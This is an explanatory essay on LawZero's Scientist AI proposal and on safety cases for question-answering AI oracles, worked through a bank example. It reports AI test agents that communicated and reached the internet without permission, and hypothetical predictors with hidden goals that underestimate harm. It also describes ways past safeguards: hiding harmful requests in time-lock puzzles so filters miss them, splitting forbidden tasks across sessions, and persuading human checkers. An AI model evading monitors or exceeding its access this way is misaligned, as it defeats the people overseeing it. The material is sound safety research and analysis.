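An appendix to *Safety from Honesty* makes the argument geometrically, treating a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. Suppose the arrow points in a random direction and 10,000 out of a billion questions matter for the harm. On average, only 0.001% of the arrow's squared length lies along those 10,000 dimensions, and the chance that at least 10% does is below e^(−400,000,000). This estimate depends on the errors being spread evenly, and it can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. A neural network's answers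 to related questions also tend to change together, which is another reason to doubt that its errors point in random directions.

C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a predictor dangerous also makes it easier to find or more accurate.

Several other assumptions also rest on argument:

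- The predictor learns what factual statements mean, even in subjects where its data contain few direct observations.
- Explanations based on facts account for the data better than explanations based only on what people say.
- Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions that users ask.
- The posterior recognises the relevant dangers well enough for the guardrail to keep the total risk below A_safe.

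The researchers also offer a simpler argument that doesn't use C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The argument doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have to use in the meantime.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns harmful tendencies that arise inside a single predictor. *Safety from Honesty* excludes four other sources of harm:

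- People may misuse an honest predictor.
- The predictor may make honest mistakes because it had too little data or computing power.
- Developers may build an agent around it.
- Several predictors may interact.

Deliberately misleading prompts are also outside the guarantee, as is the question of whether the designers have specified the right harm.

Many of the ways an answer becomes an action fall into these categories. A treasurer who asks how to steal from the bank is misusing the predictor, and a loop that repeatedly queries it for the next action makes it part of an agent. The guardrail might prevent harm in both cases, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

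Fornasiere and colleagues expect access to Scientist AI will need restrictions. For public use, they suggest allowing only factual questions and excluding questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. This would stop a user from asking for a plan directly. But the user could still submit one set of steps after another and keep the set with the highest chance of success, unless the guardrail recognised the pattern.

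*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that involves building an AI agent. The predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so another component would have to write this plan, and the guardrail could withhold it. But users who want cures will need something that proposes plans. The guardrail would then have to judge plans it couldn't have written, which is the same problem a person faces in the old dispute about tools and agents.

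### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Training for accuracy might produce a network with a hidden optimiser, a part that pursues a goal of its own. Such a network could predict accurately in training but underestimate harm after release. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that neither a random network nor the posterior has coherent goals, and that nothing in training would lead the network to acquire any as it moves from the first to the second. Under the theorem, a network with a hidden optimiser also counts as dangerous if it would cause enough harm, whatever the origin of its goal.

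This reply leaves the main disagreement unresolved. If networks that pursue goals also learn to predict better, training for accuracy will favour them even if it never rewards the consequences of their predictions, and C_bad could be large. The researchers suggest comparing networks with the same loss to see whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the updates, distinguishes the dangerous ones. They also suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Almost no random networks predict well, so sampling them at random would reveal little about the low-loss bands that matter most.

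A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal, and extracting it is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In Scientist AI, the explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, the predictor gives each reason a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false assurance that an answer is safe would therefore need a series of supporting errors. This helps with anything the system can express in words, but the researchers accept that a network could hold information in a form that never reaches the explainer.

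### Can a guardrail keep up?

A guardrail with no hidden goals may still fail to recognise a dangerous request in time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In a well-known version, the solver has to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number, N. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give N, and can use them to take a shortcut. An attack would work like this:

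1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt.
2. The filter reads the prompt but doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.
3. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request.

A cautious filter could refuse such prompts, but it would refuse harmless ones about equally often. Giving the filter as much time as the model would defeat this particular attack but would be expensive. Ball and colleagues also proved that if the model cooperates with an attacker who shares a secret key with it, no efficient filter can detect the harmful prompts. Filtering answers can fail too. For any model, they construct another model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers,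 even if the filter runs longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. They note that, by the 2025 proposal's own account, a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it checks, and ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. They also ask why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need another AI to filter its answers.

A good answer to their second question is that an honest system still needs a check on the effects of its answers. A correct recipe for a toxin, for example, is dangerous because it is correct. To answer the first, Fornasiere and colleagues draw on research in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. An untrusted system can be useful if checking its work is easier than doing it, as it often is for mathematical proofs. Ball and colleagues show that checking isn't always easier.

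The models in these proofs are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't indicate how often a guardrail would fail in practice. But they do mean that adding an outside filter can't guarantee safety for every possible model.

A guardrail's estimate is also an answer, and it can influence the agent that receives it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines agents that consult a different forecasting guardrail, SafePred. In one case, an agent handling an appeal to restore a video submitted its planned action and got a risk score of zero. It took the score to mean that all the required conditions were met, and went ahead with the action. Under Scientist AI, separate code would decide whether to permit an action, but an agent could misread that permission in the same way.

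### What exists so far

Nobody has yet published a test of a trained Scientist AI predictor. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 studied existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. It found that they could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, an ability that might help a model notice that it is in training. In July, Nvidia donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

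The design calls for training the predictor from scratch, because existing language models have learned to imitate people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests that retraining an existing model on contextualised data could still provide useful early evidence. Researchers could then test the model on pairs of statements that are identical except that one asserts a claim and the other reports that somebody made it. If many more websites repeated that a bank was sound, the model should assign a higher probability to people saying so, but hardly raise its probability that the bank was sound.

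## Building a safety case on a system that only answers questions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. LawZero presents its argument for Scientist AI as a safety case, but the theorem covers only harmful tendencies inside a single predictor. A full safety case for an oracle used at a bank would also have to account for the staff who read its answers and the software that receives them.

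### The parts of a safety case

The argument begins with a top claim, which at the bank might be "Over the next year, the oracle will cause an average of no more than five harmful bond sales in the treasury department." This claim can be tested, unlike "the oracle is safe", because it specifies the harm, the limit, the period and the place.

The safety case then divides the top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, such as "staff check most recommendations before acting on them". Each sub-claim needs evidence, and a reason to think the evidence supports it. A log showing that staff opened all the recommendations is weak evidence that they checked them, because people can open a document without reading it.

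A defeater is a fact that would break a step in the argument, such as a recording of staff approving sales without opening the document. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters. It treats an unresolved defeater as a place where the argument needs more work, not as proof that the case will fail.

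*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore energy, carmaking and healthcare adopted them later. Safety cases suit regulators who set a goal and leave each operator to show how it will meet that goal. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form.

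In these industries, a safety case covers a system's whole life, from first design to retirement. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of how they designed and built it, though they also test it against bird strikes. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to argue from tests on a finished model, which shows only that nobody found a problem. They also warn of "paper safety", where a document merely confirms a decision already made.

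### Inability, control and current practice

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four types of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause one in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it couldn't cause one given the measures around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisors that are at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

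They expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful.

The claim that a system "only answers questions" is a control argument rather than an inability argument. An inability argument has to hold even if somebody puts the model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A model that can write a valid order to sell bonds may fail that test, because anyone could connect it to a trading system. At the bank, only the missing connection prevents the sale, so evidence for the claim has to come from the bank's network and staff as well as from tests of the model. Clymer and colleagues accordingly define the system under review to include ordinary software and people.

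*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases would argue that models were unable to cause serious harm, and that this argument would stop working as models became more capable. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows how a developer could argue that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind later published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm covertly, and that the model lacked at least one of these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They couldn't tell whether "the AI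 model" included scaffolds and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also found that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

Anthropic's recent documents combine different types of safety argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests found none, and that the model couldn't have undermined those tests. The second claim, about trustworthiness, depends on the third, about inability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" about each major threat. The company also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

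These reports don't always persuade outsiders. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Models had become too capable for the existing tests to measure, so the claim about their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### Six claims inside one

The full argument for an oracle is "It only answers questions, so it cannot cause catastrophe." This assumes that a system has to carry out actions itself to cause one. The claim can be true only if at least six narrower claims are also true:

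| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No software executes the output | A list of every program that receives answers, checked against network records, and a harmless test order that goes nowhere | One spreadsheet that copies answers into the trading system |
| People who carry out answers keep real discretion | Staff catch most planted errors, have time to check and can refuse without penalty | Staff approve obvious errors, or managers require them to follow the oracle |
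| Nothing selects answers for their effects | Full records of the training signals and of how the developer chose between versions | Users' clicks, or figures on how often they return, influenced either one |
| Forecasts do not decide outcomes | Few people see them, and outcomes barely change when somebody publishes one | Withdrawals rise after a forecast, or two different forecasts would both come true |
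| Uplift is small | Trials of the current model against the best alternative, with realistic users | Many more people complete a dangerous task with the model |
| Somebody assesses series of answers as well as single ones | Testers who split a forbidden task across sessions and accounts fail to complete it | Permitted answers combine into one that the guardrail would block |

Each sub-claim covers different routes to harm. For example, if a dishonest treasurer asks how to steal from the bank, the second row offers no protection and the argument depends on the last two.

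The argument depends on all six sub-claims, so moderate confidence in each is not enough. If a developer is 95% sure of each one and treats them as independent, they should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

Some claims in the safety case are easier to test than others. An engineer can check whether the oracle is connected to the trading system, although Anthropic's misconfigured tests show that the engineer has to inspect the network itself and not a description of it. But a bank can't tell from an answer alone whether training selected that answer for its effects, so the bank has to rely on the developer's records or on an outside reviewer who has seen them.

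Discretion becomes harder to establish as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that a control argument relies on human testers finding manipulation strategies at least as good as the system's. That assumption is hard to justify once the system is as skilled as human experts. AI has already out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, so we may have passed that point for long, free-form answers. Short answers in a fixed format give a system less room to persuade.

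*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates uplift by subtracting the risk of harm without the AI assistant from the risk with it. The estimate with the assistant depends partly on how long a user would need to get around its safeguards, and whether that would put them off. The trials with novices could supply some of the numbers.

A safety case must assess series of answers as well as single answers, and this requirement is the easiest to underestimate. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks. When researchers split the same tasks into harmless-looking parts and used a separate session for each, the models refused only 5.5% to 16.6%. A safety case reporting only the first result would be badly misleading. The law's compilation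 rule for secrets addresses the same problem, because pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

The table may also be incomplete. Even if all six rows are true of the service the bank uses, a thief who copied the model could connect it to anything. A developer therefore needs a seventh claim, that nobody will steal the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers draw up their own list of routes to harm before reading the developer's, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

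### Can somebody prove it instead?

A mathematical proof can't always replace this evidence. Franco and Gershenson prove that no general method can determine, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the classic result that no program can always predict whether another will finish.

Real systems have limited memory and running time, so the question can be answered in principle, but doing so is often impractical. An agent that sees the last 10 results from its tools, each with 10 possible values, can encounter about 10 billion different histories. Franco and Gershenson show that a tester who can only watch how the agent responds must, in the worst case, try essentially all of them, because any history the tester skips may be the one that triggers the dangerous program.

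They suggest that the same reasoning applies to chatbots, since a chatbot can pass a dangerous "program" to a person who then carries it out. This comparison assumes that the person reliably follows instructions, which contradicts any claim that the person uses discretion. The results also concern methods that have to work for every possible agent, so they don't rule out a proof about one simple system. An oracle that sends text only to a screen is a better candidate for such a proof than an agent that can write and run its own code. But the proof would cover only what happens up to the screen, and the remaining sub-claims would still need evidence from people.

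### A short case for the bank

Suppose a bank wants to use an oracle that recommends bond sales, and defines a harmful sale as one that loses at least 1 million. The numbers in this example are invented.

- The oracle makes 10,000 recommendations a year, or 40 per working day.
- Of these, 0.2% would cause a harmful sale if somebody carried them out. That makes 20 a year.
- Staff act on 10% of recommendations without checking them.
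- When staff do check, they miss 10% of the harmful ones.

The bank assumes that staff carry out everything they don't reject. The expected number of harmful sales is then

N × e × (u + (1 − u) × m)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that would be harmful, u is the share that staff don't check, and m is the share of harmful recommendations that a check misses. This gives 20 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.8 harmful sales a year, which is within the limit of five.

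The safety case could then be quite short:

1. **Top claim:** over the next year, the oracle will cause an average of no more than five harmful sales in the treasury department.
2. **Setting:** 12 named staff read the answers on a screen and enter any orders themselves. The trading system rejects orders from every other source.
3. **Sub-claims:** no more than 0.2% of recommendations would be harmful, staff leave no more than 10% unchecked, and their checks miss no more than 10% of the harmful ones.
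4. **Evidence:** the bank compared 20,000 past recommendations with what happened afterwards, and planted 200 faulty ones among the current recommendations.
5. **Defeaters:** a program starts entering orders, more than 17% of recommendations go unchecked, or the developer replaces the model.

The 17% comes from the formula. If nothing else changes, expected harmful sales exceed five a year once staff stop checking about one recommendation in six.

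Now suppose the bank connects the model's output directly to the trading system. Nobody checks the answers, so u rises to 100%. The model and its answers stay the same, but the expected number of harmful sales rises from 3.8 to 20. An automatic system can also trade more often because it doesn't have to wait for staff.

| Arrangement | Recommendations a year | Unchecked | Expected harmful sales a year |
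|---|---|---|---|
| Staff enter the orders | 10,000 | 10% | 3.8 |
| Staff enter the orders but rarely check | 10,000 | 60% | 12.8 |
| The trading system executes the output | 10,000 | 100% | 20 |
| The same, with ten times as many orders | 100,000 | 100% | 200 |

The bank should also ask what would happen without an oracle. If staff working alone would make six harmful sales a year, an oracle whose answers they check would prevent about two. Connecting the same oracle to the trading system would add 14, even before the number of orders grows.

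Averages don't show how bad the worst days can be. Suppose a faulty price feed makes every recommendation harmful for an hour. Staff would receive about five and, checking them as usual, would probably carry out one. The automatic system with ten times the volume would make 50 bad sales.

Something similar has happened without any AI. On August 1, 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. A person entering one order a minute would have sent 45 in that time. Barrett and colleagues cite the case because privileged access and the failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the loss, without stealth or cunning.

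The bank could connect the system and still protect itself. If fixed limits in the trading system rejected 95% of harmful orders, the automatic arrangement would produce one harmful sale a year at the original volume, fewer than the staff let through. The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on the alternative. The bank could also use both, with staff entering the orders and the limits applying to those orders too.

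### What voids the case after approval

An approved safety case is valid only while the setting matches its description. The most obvious way the setting could change is through a new integration. For example, an employee might write a short script that copies recommendations into the trading system under their own name, to avoid typing them in. The case would then be void, but no one in charge would know, because the orders would appear to come from an authorised person.

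Anthropic discovered a gap of this sort in its own protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the company's blocking filters for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The filters were off for eleven months, and about 50,000 people had access. The company's first Risk Report, in February 2026, didn't cover these platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk at the time of that report from very low to low. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

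The behaviour of the people in the setting can also change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a worked case with an open defeater, which is that continued use of agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The paper rates this defeater as high and states that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it. The approval data from coding agents are consistent with this. The bank can't promise that its staff will still be checking recommendations in a year, but it can keep planting faulty ones and stop using the oracle when staff miss too many of them.

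A more accurate model can lead to more harmful sales. Suppose an update halves the share of harmful recommendations to 0.1%. Staff notice the improvement and stop checking half of the recommendations. The remaining errors are also subtler, so checks miss half of them instead of a tenth. Expected harmful sales are then 10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 a year, almost twice as many as before. The developer could truthfully report a lower error rate even though the bank would be over its limit.

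The evidence behind a safety case also weakens as models become more capable. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase an ability that their safety case relies on the model lacking. They recommend that each case state how long it is valid and which observations would invalidate it. Anthropic now does some of this. Its policy requires a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment. The company later raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

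However, a report every three to six months can't catch a script that somebody wrote yesterday, so software has to enforce the most important conditions continuously. The trading system could, for instance, require a physical key press for each order. Someone also needs the authority and the duty to act on a warning. Lu and Bengio describe how an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that its test agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The team didn't recognise what this meant, and the tests continued until security monitoring led to a wider investigation on July 19.

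### Safeguards that fail together

A developer may accept that the question-only restriction is imperfect and rely on other safeguards to catch what it misses. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent. If they always failed together, all ten would fail in 10% of cases, and the last nine would add nothing.

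The failures of real safeguards are usually partly correlated. Suppose the bank has three safeguards: the restriction to answering questions, the treasurer's check, and a guardrail that reviews each answer. Each fails in 10% of dangerous cases. If they are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of those cases. Now suppose a common cause disables all three in 2% of dangerous cases. Each can still fail 10% of the time overall, but all three now fail together in about 2.05% of cases, roughly 20 times as often. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

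The restriction and the treasurer's check can fail for the same reason. If somebody connects the oracle to the trading system, the restriction is gone, and the treasurer no longer has to read the answer before the sale. Pressure to work faster can gradually weaken both, since it encourages staff to skip checks and write scripts that act on the oracle's answers. A safety case that treats the two as independent layers therefore overstates how much protection they provide.

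A misleading answer can also defeat several safeguards at once. If a recommendation relies on a false but plausible price, the treasurer may accept it, and a guardrail that reads the same price may pass it. The Scientist AI bound doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by poor data. Shared software can also make safeguards fail together. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters also turned off the logging, so there were no records that might have revealed the failure.

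Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making AI safe and find that the ones developers can most easily adopt share nearly all their weaknesses. Scientist AI shares few of them, which makes it a useful addition even if it is less reliable than its designers hope. But they expect it to be less capable for now, so companies may not want to use it. They also think a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools. In that case, the restriction to answering questions would fail because human discretion had failed.

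The bank can reduce these overlaps by choosing safeguards that depend on different things. A daily limit on sales works even if the treasurer is inattentive or the oracle is persuasive. A second price source protects against errors in the first. Lu and Bengio recommend monitoring that receives copies of a system's actions through a one-way channel and reports to somebody else, so that the system can't alter the records. None of these safeguards requires the oracle to be well behaved, but they all depend on the bank's engineers, any of whom might switch off several at once.

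### Does the restriction remove risk or move it?

Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce it. Restricting a system to answering questions eliminates some hazards. An oracle with no connection to a trading system can't send a thousand orders a second, keep retrying a failed sale, or cancel somebody else's gym booking. These protections don't depend on the model having good goals or the treasurer being careful. Even if staff carried out every recommendation without reading it, they could enter orders only as fast as they could type. The restriction is also easier to verify than a claim about a neural network's goals.

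For other hazards, the restriction changes who carries out the harmful step. In the worked example, it cut harmful sales from 20 a year to 3.8 when staff checked most recommendations, but only to 12.8 when they didn't. The difference was due entirely to the staff. The restriction removes almost none of the risk from an answer that is dangerous as soon as one person has it, such as a working recipe for a toxin. A forecast can also start a bank run without the system having any connection to the bank.

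The claim that restricting an AI to answering questions mostly moves risk to whoever acts on the answers is right about harms that need only one answer and one willing person. It is less accurate for harms that need speed, persistence or many actions, which account for much of the fear of powerful AI. The restriction helps against these harms only while people keep the oracle disconnected, and the appeal of agents, as Gwern argues, gives people a reason to connect it.

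Moving a risk to somebody else can be reasonable. A treasurer, for example, may have more information about the bank than is available to any model, and can notice that a buyer is in trouble or that the market is closed. In safety engineering, someone has to own the residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions, and decide whether to accept it. British regulation generally expects the owner to reduce this risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

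An executor can do this job only if they have the information, the time and the authority to refuse. A developer who sells an oracle to a bank should therefore tell the bank the oracle's error rate and known weaknesses, and notify it of every model update. A treasurer who doesn't know that one recommendation in 500 would harm the bank can't decide how carefully to check the oracle's recommendations.
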